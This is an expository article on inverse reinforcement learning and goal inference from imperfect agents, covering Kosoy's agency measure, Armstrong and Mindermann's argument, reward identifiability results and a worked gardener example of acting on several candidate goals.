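# Acting on several candidate utility functions inferred from one imperfect person

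## How an imperfect agent's goal can be inferred at all

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists have studied it since the 1940s as revealed preference, for example by inferring shoppers' preferences from their purchases. AI researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a goal and searches for behaviour that achieves it. Much of the interest comes from the prospect of AI systems that help people. Few people could write down everything they care about, so it would be useful for such a system to infer their goals from their behaviour.

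People are only moderately good at getting what they want. They forget things, plan badly, give up early and hold false beliefs, so the behaviour a helper observes reflects both their goals and their mistakes. If the helper cannot fully separate the two, it is left with several possible goals that each explain the behaviour fairly well, and it still has to act. How it should act depends on whether a goal can be inferred from behaviour at all, which some researchers deny.

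### Policies, goals and description length

An agent takes actions and receives observations in turn. Its *policy* is a rule for what it does after every possible history of actions and observations, including those that never occur. A *utility function* gives each possible course of events a number, which is higher the better that course is for the agent. Since the agent does not know exactly how the environment will respond, it also has a *prior*, which gives a probability to each way the environment might behave. A policy and a prior together determine how likely each course of events is. The policy's *expected utility* is the average utility of all courses of events, weighted by those probabilities.

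If the agent is a gardener, for example, the observations are the weather, the soil and the state of the plants, and the actions include digging, sowing and watering. One utility function that might describe the gardener is the number of kilograms of food the garden yields.

The last tool is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which measures how complicated an object is by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A sequence of a million zeros has a short program, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't, because no program can do much better than list them. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount can be large, so statements about K hold only up to a constant. Policies, priors and utility functions all have a complexity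 in this sense.

### Why every policy maximises something

Searching for a utility function that the observed policy maximises can't reveal an agent's goal, because every policy maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can define a function that gives 1 to every course of events in which the agent does exactly what the policy prescribes, and 0 to everything else. The policy maximises this contrived function under any prior. By this standard, a gardener who scatters seed on concrete perfectly pursues the goal of scattering seed on concrete in just that way, and even a rock perfectly pursues the goal of staying where it is. A contrived prior can also make any policy look optimal. If an agent believes that any departure from its habits brings disaster, those habits are optimal for almost any goal.

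A natural fix is to require that the goal be much simpler than the policy it explains, but this seems to fail for an exactly optimal agent. Under this requirement, "grow food" would be a good explanation of the gardener because it compresses thousands of separate decisions into one aim. But an optimal agent's policy can be described as "the best policy for this utility function under this prior", which is hardly longer than the descriptions of the goal and the prior themselves. An optimal policy could then never be much more complex than its goal.

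### Kosoy's graded measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a way round this in a forum comment. Her definition turns on how hard it is to match the agent's success. Pick a utility function U and a prior, and work out the expected utility of the observed policy. Now consider every policy that does at least as well by U, and find the least complex of them. If even that one is far more complex than U and the prior together, the agent is achieving something that a simple rule could not, and U is a compact account of what it is achieving. Formally, a policy has agency of at least g if there are a U and a prior such that every policy π′ with at least the same expected utility satisfies

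complexity(π′) ≥ complexity(U) + complexity(prior) + g.

The complexity of the prior here is its distance, in bits, from a default prior that favours simple environments. An agent cannot get a high score just by having strange beliefs, because the score is penalised for this distance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for the gardener's policy is 1,000 bits long. The goal "grow food", together with the gardener's beliefs about soil and weather, takes 300 bits, and the simplest policy that harvests as much as the gardener does takes 800. The gardener then has 800 − 300 = 500 bits of agency with respect to food. For the contrived goal "behave exactly like this gardener", the simplest policy that does as well as the gardener takes at most 1,000 bits, because the gardener's own policy qualifies. The goal also takes about 1,000 bits, because a program for its utility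 function can be used to recover the policy by checking which action the function rewards after each history. The difference is about zero. Compressing the utility function doesn't change this, because it also shortens the program for the policy. A goal such as growing food can be far simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve it.

In the forum version, Kosoy's measure of complexity combined five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory that the finished policy uses, and the time and memory needed to prepare it beforehand. Times enter as logarithms, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as writing n bits into the program. She first thought the time and memory terms were necessary because of the problem with optimal policies, but then noticed that program length alone is enough if the prior is rich. The Solomonoff prior gives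 every computable environment a probability that shrinks with the length of its program, and no computer can calculate it exactly. The phrase "the best policy under the Solomonoff prior" therefore describes a policy that no finite program matches.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview of her research programme, built on this simpler version and named it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. In symbols,

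g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. M is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of M settles which environments count as simple, so it stands in for the agent's prior.

ADAM gives an infinite score to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior. A policy that a computer can run scores no more than its own complexity, up to a constant, so one can read g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. For the gardener, that is 500 of 1,000 bits. Switching the machine that defines K changes the score only by a constant.

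A variant of the measure replaces min K(π′), the complexity of the simplest rival, with minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the observed one. Simpler policies are more likely to be drawn. *PreDCA*, another writer's summary of the proposal that the measure serves, uses this form. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the gardener and the goal takes four bits to describe, the gardener scores ten minus four, or six bits. Up to a constant, the variant never gives a higher score than the simplest-rival version, because the probability includes the chance of drawing the simplest rival. It can give a lower score when a great many rivals of similar complexity do equally well. Whether the two versions always agree up to a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers the simplest-rival version because she can show that,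 under it, computable policies reach arbitrarily high levels of agency.

Counting only program length can make g small even for a powerful optimiser. In the comments on the forum copy of the overview, *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023), a reader pointed out that such an optimiser can have a very short program. The program needs only a generic search procedure, the goal, and a search budget set by an extremely fast-growing function. It pursues its goal very well, but its description is little longer than the goal's. Kosoy answered that she knew of the problem and regards this ADAM as a toy model. A realistic model would have to penalise computing time, as the forum definition did.

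### The case that behaviour cannot reveal goals

The best-known argument against all of this is in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person into a reward function R, which plays the role of the utility function, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). To set aside the question of how the observer learns, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

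Armstrong and Mindermann first prove, in one line, that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces that policy. For example, a gardener may want food, or may want the garden dead and be bad at killing it. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they also note that whatever a helper does without knowing the reward function, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

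Preferring simple hypotheses usually removes results of this kind, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that it does not remove this one. They give three absurd pairs that fit any policy: a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero for everything; a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does; and the second pair with both parts negated. A short program can build each of these from the policy. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity. Similarly, if a sensible pair (p, R) fits, so does its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in the exact opposite way, and the two have nearly the same complexity.

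Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps, assuming a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. They present the remaining claim, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, as a conjecture, and support it by noting how much detail an accurate account of human error would need. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine; a full planner would have to include the size of that difference. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and within one person from one occasion to the next. The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself, because a helper that cannot tell a goal from its opposite is worse than no helper.

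They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that observation cannot supply, about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions. Most existing methods implicitly make such an assumption by treating people as optimal apart from random mistakes, which goes wrong when the mistakes are systematic.

### What Kosoy's reply settles

Kosoy takes the opposite view, arguing from ADAM that behaviour can reveal a utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann's examples all score poorly under ADAM's definition. If the reward is always zero, every policy does equally well, including the simplest, so the score cannot rise above roughly zero. A reward for doing whatever the policy does is the contrived function again, and it scores about zero. Negating that reward makes the observed policy the worst possible, so any policy can match it. The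 opposite of the food goal, wanting the garden barren, also scores poorly because doing nothing would serve it better than years of digging and sowing.

So the measure separates the sensible goal from the absurd ones without a catalogue of human biases, but it doesn't refute the theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann looked for the shortest complete explanation of the behaviour, including the planner. Kosoy looks for the goal at which the agent's success is hardest to match, bit for bit, which assumes that agents are better than simple rules at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann could fairly call that a normative assumption, in which case the dispute is less about whether assumptions are necessary than about whether a single general one is enough.

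The assumption is reasonable, but it creates a problem when people fail systematically. Suppose a gardener overwaters the tomatoes every summer and loses half of them. Each lost tomato makes the gardener's success at growing food easier to match, while "keep the soil wet" becomes a better explanation of the gardener's behavior. A friend would recognize the overwatering as a mistake, but the measure counts it only as less success at growing food.

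Much of what the reply needs is also unproved. Kosoy holds the prior fixed, scores every utility function, and keeps those that score at or near the maximum as *candidates* for the agent's goal. She does not expect the result to be stable for every object. The candidates for a rock may change completely with the programming language used to measure complexity, and the hope is that candidates become stable as g grows. If the prior is also unknown, some ambiguity is permanent. A gardener who stores a lot of water may think drought is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread it. Both lead to the same behaviour, so at best one can recover the product of probability and utility.

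Kosoy conjectured that the goal of an ideal agent, one with infinite g and a known prior, is essentially unique, meaning that any two utility functions for which the same policy is ideal would agree locally, up to a change of units and zero point. The conjecture is false as stated. One counterexample, raised in the thread under *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, concerns an action that the agent never performs. If the utility of everything that would follow that action is lowered, the agent still never performs it, and its behaviour is just as optimal as before. Another reader constructed two utility functions that both reward a long opening run of one observation, but along different curves, so that the same policy is best for both. That policy is very simple and has almost no agency, so the example may not apply to the cases that matter. Kosoy has marked the conjecture as false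 but thinks other versions might hold.

A weaker result would be enough for a helper, which need not identify the right utility function if acting on any high-scoring one would serve the person nearly as well. Alongside her original forum definition, Kosoy conjectured that for agents with enough g, the best policy for one candidate loses very little when judged by another. She soon came to think her formal statement of this conjecture was also wrong, and again hoped for a repaired version. A later progress note attached to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, with plans running into 2025, lists advances in several neighbouring areas but no repaired theorem. It also remains a conjecture that policies produced by coin-flipping rarely score high, and without that result, someone using the measure might infer goals from random behaviour.

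### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a system pursues a goal, rather than which goal it has. For a given utility function they construct, at each level of competence, the most random policy that achieves that level. They then pick the policy that best predicts the observed behaviour and score how much better it predicts than a blind guess. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, against 0.69 for a mouse that always does. They rule out the contrived function by letting utility depend only on chosen features of the world, such as where the cheese ends up, and never on the actions themselves. The score is the same for a system that reliably achieves a goal and one that reliably defeats it, so this measure does not break the mirror-image tie (they note that attaching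 a sign would fix this). The best-scoring goal can also be the wrong one, even when the agent is optimal. When they widened the target area in a small grid world, the agent's score on its true goal fell because success had become easy, while the best score over all goals stayed high. The agent always walked to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the true one.

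### Superimitation

Kosoy wants to infer goals for *superimitation*, in which one agent (the imitator) receives the policy of another (the original) and pursues the original's goals significantly better than the original can. A superimitator of the gardener, for example, would use methods that the gardener never thought of. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning aims only for behaviour that is as good as the demonstrator's, or better only because it is less noisy.

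The idea belongs to a proposal for building a safe AI that Kosoy first called PreDCA (for precursor detection, classification and assistance), then Physicalist Superimitation, and now Computational Superimitation. *PreDCA* describes an AI that looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently, works out which of them is its user, infers that user's utility function and acts on it. The AI infers the utility function the user had before it started running, so it has no incentive to change the user into someone easier to satisfy. The proposal answers the objection that no observer ever sees a whole policy by treating the user as a program that the universe is running, since the program determines what the user would do even in situations that never arise. "Policy" can then cover more than outward behaviour, possibly including some of a person's private thinking.

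The underlying mathematical framework used to require that running more computations in the universe could never lower an agent's utility. This ruled out the values of anyone who thinks some experiences are worse than no experience at all. Kosoy considered this by far the framework's biggest problem and has since outlined a solution. She sets aside the broader objection that people have no utility function to infer, arguing that calling an AI "safe" or "good" already assumes that its users have more or less definite values.

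For superimitation to work, the imitator must have some advantage over the original. It could have more sensors and more ways to act, but Kosoy finds that disappointing and would rather rely on greater computing power, which lets the imitator think further ahead towards the same goal. She also points out a harder problem: the goal can be inferred more or less perfectly only in the limit of infinite g, but an original with infinite g is already optimal, so the imitator can't improve on it. With any finite g, the goal stays partly ambiguous, and errors in the inferred goal may cancel what the imitator gains by pursuing it more skilfully.

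## Why moderate competence fits many goals

The more goals an imperfect person serves fairly well, the more ambiguous their actual goal is. In a small enough example, we can count these goals.

### The garden example

Suppose a gardener could follow any of 1,024 policies, each equally likely to be picked at random. A policy is a complete set of habits for digging, sowing, watering and mowing. The gardener's own policy produces some beans, a bright border and an untrimmed hedge full of birds. An observer considers food, beauty and wildlife as possible goals. For each goal, the observer holds the gardener's beliefs fixed, ranks the policies, and counts the gardener's policy and every other that does at least as well.

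For food the count is 8. A random policy does as well as the gardener one time in 128 (2⁷), so the gardener's success is worth 7 bits. Subtracting the 3 bits needed to describe the goal gives a score of 4. This is the random-policy form of Kosoy's graded agency, applied to one goal at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Goal | Policies at least as good | Bits of success | Bits to describe the goal | Score | Weight |
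|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Beauty | 16 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Wildlife | 16 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| "Behave exactly like this gardener" | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | dropped |

The contrived goal scores zero, as before, because describing it uses up all ten bits. The other three goals are the candidates, and together with their weights they form the *spread* that a helper has to act on.

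The weights are proportional to 2 raised to the power of the score, so they stand in the ratio 16 to 16 to 8. This rule is a stipulation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* doesn't specify weights, and Kosoy has called a formula she presented elsewhere a best guess. The rule is naturally connected to one variant of her measure, which averages over all goals and gives simpler ones more influence. Up to constants, that variant is the logarithm of the sum of these same powers of 2, and each weight is a candidate's share of that sum. The rule is also sensitive to the choice of programming language, because changing the language can easily add a bit to a goal's description, and a single extra bit halves the goal's weight relative to the others.

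A more skilled gardener might have a policy that is the best of all 1,024 for food. Suppose 64 policies do at least as well as this one for beauty, and 128 do for wildlife. The scores become 7, 2 and 0 bits, and food takes about 96 per cent of the weight, even if wildlife is kept in with its score of zero. The observer uses the same list of goals and the same rule for weighing them as before, so the weights change only because the gardener is more skilled.

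Chance explains little of why the first gardener's policy fits three goals. If the rankings for different goals were unrelated, the probability of a policy scoring at least s bits on a goal of k bits would be at most 2^−(k+s). There are at most 2^k goals of that length, so the expected number of accidental fits at each length is at most 2^−s, or one in sixteen at four bits. The policy fits all three goals because their rankings overlap. Good soil, regular watering and varied planting help vegetables, flowers and insects, so a policy near the top for one goal is often near the top for the others. The goals conflict at the very top, where growing the last few kilograms of beans takes space from the flowers.

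Different goals can have the same best policy, though. If the best policy for food were also the best for beauty, no amount of skill would distinguish the two goals, and beauty would score 8 bits to food's 7 only because it is simpler to describe.

A helper now offers the first gardener four plans. One leaves the garden unchanged. The other three are not among the 1,024, because the helper has tools and knowledge that the gardener lacks. The four plans have the following utilities under each candidate.

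| Plan | Food | Beauty | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable beds | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Mixed plot | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Unchanged | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Meadow | 0 | 70 | 100 |

Vegetable beds are the best plan if the goal is food, and the meadow is best if the goal is beauty or wildlife. The table also puts all three candidate goals on a common scale, which cannot be inferred from the gardener's behaviour alone.

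### Ambiguity that skill does not remove

Some of the ambiguity in a person's goal has nothing to do with incompetence, and a flawless gardener would leave it too.

The most harmless ambiguity is between utility functions that agree about every possible choice. Counting the harvest in grams instead of kilograms, or adding ten to every outcome, changes no decision. Squaring the harvest changes some decisions. Suppose a gardener can have a certain 5 kilograms or a coin toss between 0 and 8. If she values kilograms, she prefers the 5, because the toss averages 4, but if she values squared kilograms, she prefers the toss, which averages 32 against 25. When a reader asked Kosoy whether such a transformation would leave an agent's behaviour the same, she answered that it would not, because it changes the expected values.

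A less obvious equivalence involves rewards that cancel over time. Suppose a gardener gains ten points for filling the water butt and loses ten for emptying it, adjusted for how much the gardener discounts the future. Whatever happens, these extra points add up to an amount fixed by the starting state, so they cannot affect what the gardener does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general theorem that, even for an agent whose choices follow a known noise formula, behaviour identifies a reward only up to extra terms of this kind, however rich the data. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the gardener values a full water butt in itself or only for what the water will do, but a helper that discounts the future as the gardener does doesn't need to know.

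Situations that the person never meets are more dangerous, because a helper tends to create them. For example, two gardeners might sow seeds of which half sprout. One gets two points for each seed that sprouts, and the other gets one point for each seed sown. Both expect one point per seed sown, so they behave identically. If a helper then offers seed that always sprouts, the first gardener would pay a good deal for it and the second would pay nothing.

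*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when an observer infers a reward in one environment and uses it in another. It proves, for the three standard models of how behaviour depends on reward, that if the probabilities of what follows an action differ even slightly between the two environments, some of the rewards that fit the behaviour are as far apart as possible in the new one, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The same holds if the helper is more or less patient than the person it learned from, provided that the person's actions make any difference to what happens next. These are worst cases over all the rewards that fit, and simpler rewards may well transfer better. Watching the person in more settings also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports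 a proof that transfer is guaranteed, even when the reward itself remains ambiguous, if the environments' tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no table is a weighted combination of the others.

Different goals can also be hard to tell apart because they share instrumental steps. In March, a gardener who wants food and a gardener who wants flowers both buy a spade, spread compost and mend the hose. Greater skill makes them look more alike at this stage, because both do these jobs properly. An observer who saw each gardener's whole policy could tell them apart by what they do in April, but a real observer may have seen only March.

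Suboptimality is the only source of ambiguity specific to partial competence. An observer who knows that a gardener is perfect can rule out any goal that another policy would serve better. With an imperfect gardener, the observer has to keep goals that the gardener serves only fairly well, and must decide how far from optimal the gardener's behavior may be.

### Is a perfect agent's goal unique?

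If Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture had held, perfection would have removed nearly all the ambiguity. Its exact claim was that for any two computable utility functions with the same ideal policy, and around any course of events x, there are constants α > 0 and β such that

U₁(y) = αU₂(y) + β

for every course of events y that shares a long enough opening with x. The constants may vary from one x to another. Kosoy asked only for this local agreement because a small change to rewards that occur a limited number of times may never tip a decision. She hoped that the rewards in the long run would be unique.

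The conjecture failed on situations never met, the ones that would follow an action the agent never takes. Kosoy suggested four repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations and not on actions.
- Allow only what she calls instrumental reward functions, which depend on the futures open to the agent.
- Compare the two functions only along the courses of events that the policy actually produces. She warned that this might be too weak for superimitation, which needs to know the value of things the original never did.
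- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take. She did not see how to extend this to finite g.

The other counterexample shows that the first repair is not enough. Let k be the number of times a particular observation, say a frost-free day, occurs in an opening run before the first interruption. One utility function is 1 − 2^−k and the other is 1 − 3^−k, and both are 1 if the run never ends. Neither depends on actions. Given a suitable prior, always taking the same action is best for both. If the conjecture's equation held near the endless run, then α + β would have to be 1, and 2^−n would have to equal α × 3^−n for every large n. But then α would equal (3/2)^n, which changes with n, while α must be constant.

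The reader who constructed this counterexample suspected that the problem would remain for agents with infinite g, but had no example. A perfect agent's goal is much clearer than an imperfect one's in cases like the garden, but nobody has proved that a perfect agent's goal is always unique.

### How much error to tolerate

Inverse reinforcement learning offers another approach to suboptimality. Theorists in the field used to look for the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function for which the demonstrated policy is exactly optimal. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) replaced this yes-or-no test with a graded one called rewards compatibility. It measures how far the demonstrated policy's expected total reward under a reward function r, J^E(r), falls short of the best that any policy could expect, J\*(r). The smaller the shortfall,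 the better r fits.

Their example is a woman who can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup. Her true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1, so she eats the muffin. A reward function that gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and −1 to the soup falls outside the feasible set, yet it describes her almost perfectly, and the muffin's shortfall from the best option is only 0.01. But the shortfall is also 0.01 under a function that gives 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup. Her choice is therefore evidence about the muffin, but not about how she ranks the cake and the soup.

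This shows why tolerance for error matters to a helper. If the tolerance is zero, the muffin is a best choice under every reward function that fits, so a helper can safely serve it whichever function is true. Raising the tolerance to 0.01 admits functions with different best choices, including one under which the helper should serve the soup she hates.

Raising Δ, the largest shortfall allowed, can only add reward functions to the feasible set. With rewards between −1 and 1 over H steps, a Δ of 2H admits every reward function. A later paper, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), extends the definition to people whose shortfall under their true reward lies in a known range from L to U. If L is zero, this again enlarges the feasible set, but an L above zero excludes every reward under which the person's behaviour is optimal. One of the paper's proofs uses a person who always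 takes the first of two actions, where the first yields a reward of θ and the second yields nothing. If the shortfall may be anything from 0 to U, θ can lie anywhere between −U and 1. If the observer is certain that the shortfall is at least L, θ must lie between −U and −L, so an observer who is too sure of the person's incompetence will conclude that they dislike the action they always take.

Lazzati and his co-authors also proved that nobody can learn the whole feasible set efficiently when there are many possible situations. Even in a simplified class of environments where rewards depend on a few known features, an algorithm may need at least one observation of the person's choice in every situation. The set is also generally infinite, so no program could list it in full. They suggest testing candidate reward functions one at a time instead. In those simplified environments, the number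 of observations their algorithm needs doesn't grow with the number of situations. A helper built this way could test candidates, but someone would still have to propose them.

A tolerance measured in units of reward also depends on the scale of the reward function. Dividing the function by a thousand changes none of the person's choices but divides the shortfall by a thousand, so without fixed units almost any goal could pass. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring that rewards are never negative and add up to one. Kosoy's count of policies avoids it too, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies.

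### Narrowing the set again

Kim and colleagues' main result is that several imperfect demonstrators can identify a reward even if none of them is near perfect. For each demonstrator, the observer states an upper limit on the shortfall from optimal behavior and keeps the rewards consistent with that limit. The joint set contains the rewards kept for every demonstrator, so adding people can shrink it but never enlarge it.

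A new demonstrator can rule out a reward that fits every earlier demonstrator. Suppose the earlier demonstrators together covered 20 combinations of situation and action. A reward of 0.05 for each of those combinations, and nothing for any other, makes all of those demonstrators look perfect. A new demonstrator spends half the time on combinations that none of them tried. Under this reward, the newcomer falls short by half of 0.05, or 0.025. If the observer knows that the newcomer's true shortfall is smaller than that, the observer can rule out this reward.

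*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that imperfect demonstrators can shrink the set of candidate rewards considerably, but it required an optimal demonstrator as well. Kim and colleagues dropped that requirement. They also showed that two standard methods, which fit a single reward to all the data at once, can keep a fixed error even when the demonstrations are good enough to make the set-based method's error arbitrarily small. One reason is that likelihood-based methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it is a habit rather than a goal.

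The approach has drawbacks for a helper with a single user. It assumes that the demonstrators share a reward, but the gardener's neighbours may want something else from their gardens. The helper could treat the gardener's seasons as different demonstrators if the goal stayed the same throughout. The limits on the shortfall must also be correct, since a limit that is too strict excludes the true reward. Some useless rewards always survive, such as one that values every action in every situation equally, so Kim and colleagues add further rules for choosing among the survivors.

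An observer who knows the pattern of a person's mistakes can learn much more about what the person wants. In a model that economists and AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so worse mistakes are rarer. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer can infer from such behaviour how the person ranks all policies in the environment where the behaviour is observed. Perfectly optimal behaviour usually reveals only which policies are best. For example, if a perfect gardener always plants beans, we can't tell whether roses or gravel would come second. But if the gardener is Boltzmann-rational and chooses roses a fifth of the time and gravel one time in fifty, we can infer a preference for roses over gravel.

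So mistakes can make a goal clearer to an observer who has an exact formula for them, as the Boltzmann observer does. The observer in the garden example knows only that the gardener does fairly well, and real observers are nearer to that position. Skalse and Abate found that an inference based on the Boltzmann model gets the full ranking of policies right only if the model is correct about everything except perhaps how noisy the person is. To get just the best policies right, it is enough that the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A gardener who overwaters the tomatoes every summer fails even that condition, because the most frequent action is a mistake.

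### Slack in shopping data

Economists met the same problem decades earlier with records of what people buy. In the 1960s, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that increases with the amount of each good, as long as the choices never imply a circular preference, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Real shoppers often contradict themselves, so in the early 1970s he proposed an index of how inconsistent their choices are.

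Suppose the gardener spends £10 a week on packets of vegetable seed and bags of bird food. In the first week, seed costs £1 a packet and bird food £2 a bag, and the gardener buys two packets and four bags. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the gardener buys four packets and two bags. Each week, the gardener could have bought the other week's basket for £8 and had £2 left over. No utility function that increases with both goods can fit both choices, because the first week's choice implies that the gardener prefers the first basket and the second week's choice implies the reverse.

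Afriat's remedy is to let the shopper waste part of the budget. A utility function fits at efficiency e if it rates each chosen basket at least as highly as every basket that would have cost no more than e times the amount spent. At an efficiency of 1, this is ordinary maximisation. Afriat's index is the highest efficiency at which some increasing utility function fits. For this gardener it is 0.8, because £8 is just enough to buy the other basket.

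Lowering e weakens all these conditions, so a function that fits at one level also fits at every lower level, and more functions fit as e falls. Here s is the number of packets of seed and b is the number of bags of bird food. At 0.8, one function that fits is the smaller of s + 2b and 2s + b. At 0.6, the sum s + b also fits, which describes a gardener who regards seed and bird food as interchangeable. So does the smaller of s and b, which describes a gardener who has no use for one without the other. These two gardeners would want quite different help. By 0.2, the purchases fit even a gardener who cares only about seed.

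Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index for 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that a fair draw would decide which account paid out. The price of putting money into each account varied between choices. The average score was 0.881, so removing the contradictions required cutting budgets by about 12 per cent on average. Scores varied widely, and were higher on average among younger people and those with higher incomes and more education. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and family structure. This suggests the index reflects something about the quality of people's decisions outside the experiment, although the correlation cannot show what causes what.

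If an economist requires perfect efficiency, no increasing utility function fits the choices of someone who scores 0.881. One fits only when the economist lowers the requirement to 0.881, and lowering it further to allow for doubts about the data lets in more. Even when a person is consistent and scores 1, many functions fit their 25 choices.

Consistency also isn't the same as competence. A person who always put everything into the first account would score a perfect 1, although switching to the second account whenever it was cheaper would have paid more at the same odds. Afriat's index measures how well the best-fitting utility function accounts for the purchases, and that function may describe a consistent mistake. Like the other methods, the index needs a restriction to exclude empty explanations. A utility function that gives every basket the same value would fit any purchases, so Afriat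 requires that more is better. Kosoy uses the length of the goal's description for the same purpose.

### A clear goal or room for improvement

A person's room for improvement makes their goal unclear, but it also lets a helper be useful. Kosoy raised this difficulty about superimitation. Suppose the helper can use only the gardener's own 1,024 policies. It can be 96 per cent sure that the more skilled gardener wants food, but it cannot help, because that gardener already follows the best policy for food. For the first gardener, up to seven policies would produce more food, and the best of them is the one the skilled gardener follows. Switching to it would move the first gardener from eighth place to first if the goal is food, but from 16th to 64th if it is beauty, and from 16th to 128th if it is wildlife.

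More powerful tools make possible both larger gains and larger losses. Compared with leaving the garden alone, planting vegetable beds gains 70 points if the goal is food and loses 30 if it is wildlife, and the meadow does the reverse. Since the candidate utility functions disagree most about extreme plans, a stronger helper can do more damage if it makes the same error about the person's goal.

Kosoy hopes the helper can keep an advantage while the error shrinks. In the mathematical version she has in mind, the person and the helper both approach the ideal agent as their computing power grows, but the helper approaches it faster. The person would then be competent enough for the helper to infer the goal accurately, and the helper would still be ahead. No one has yet proved the theorem she wants, which would show that a helper with richer observations can infer someone's utility function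 and, over a long enough time, serve it better than the person could alone.

The loss from ambiguity also depends on which plans are available. The mixed plot beats the unchanged garden by 30 points for food, 20 for beauty and 25 for wildlife, so the helper could improve on the gardener's own efforts without learning which of the three goals is right. The mixed plot would score 40 points lower than vegetable beds if the goal is food, and 45 lower than the meadow if it is wildlife.

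## What the weights on the candidates mean

The helper in the garden example puts a weight of 0.4 on food, 0.4 on beauty and 0.2 on wildlife, and what it should do depends on what those weights measure. If it plants the mixed plot, it may be hedging because it doesn't know which goal the gardener has, or it may be dividing the garden among three things the gardener wants. A helper that is hedging should change the plan as soon as it learns more, but that reason doesn't apply if the gardener wants all three.

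### Three readings of "food 0.4"

If the weight is a probability, the gardener has a single goal, and the helper thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is food. The number describes the helper's knowledge, so helpers with different evidence can reasonably assign different numbers. As evidence accumulates, the probability should approach 1 if food is the goal and 0 if it isn't.

The weight could instead be a degree of fit, a measure of how well the gardener's behaviour serves the goal of growing food compared with other ways of behaving. The same behaviour can fit several goals well, however much the helper learns about it. The goal-directedness scores of MacDermott and colleagues are an example. Each utility function is scored separately, so a high score for one doesn't lower another's. Dividing each score by the total makes the scores add up to one, like probabilities, but they still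 measure fit.

The weight could instead be a share of what matters to the person. The gardener wants food, beauty and wildlife all at once, and food makes up two-fifths of what matters to them. This share is a fact about the gardener, so it should stay about the same even if they knew exactly what each plan would bring and had thought it over at length. A share also needs a common scale, because "two-fifths" has no meaning until someone specifies how many kilograms of beans matter as much as one pair of nesting blackbirds.

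### From fit to probability

Bayes' theorem can turn a fit into a probability, but it needs two things that the fit doesn't supply:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × P(behaviour | goal).

P(goal), the prior, is how plausible each goal was before anyone watched the gardener. P(behaviour | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if the gardener had that goal. For an imperfect person, the likelihood has to account for how often they make mistakes and which ones they make.

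*PreDCA* gives each utility function U a probability proportional to 2^−K(U), divided by the fraction of policies that serve U at least as well as the observed one. The weights in the garden example came from this formula. The factor 2^−K(U) is a prior that favours simple goals. The rest of the formula is a likelihood only if people make mistakes in a particular way. If each goal ranks the 1,024 policies without ties, the formula is correct when the chance of a gardener following the r-th best policy is proportional to 1/r. A gardener who wants food would then follow the best policy for food 13 per cent of the time, the eighth best 1.7 per cent of the time, and one from the bottom half 9 per cent of the time. These percentages would have to be checked against how real gardeners behave.

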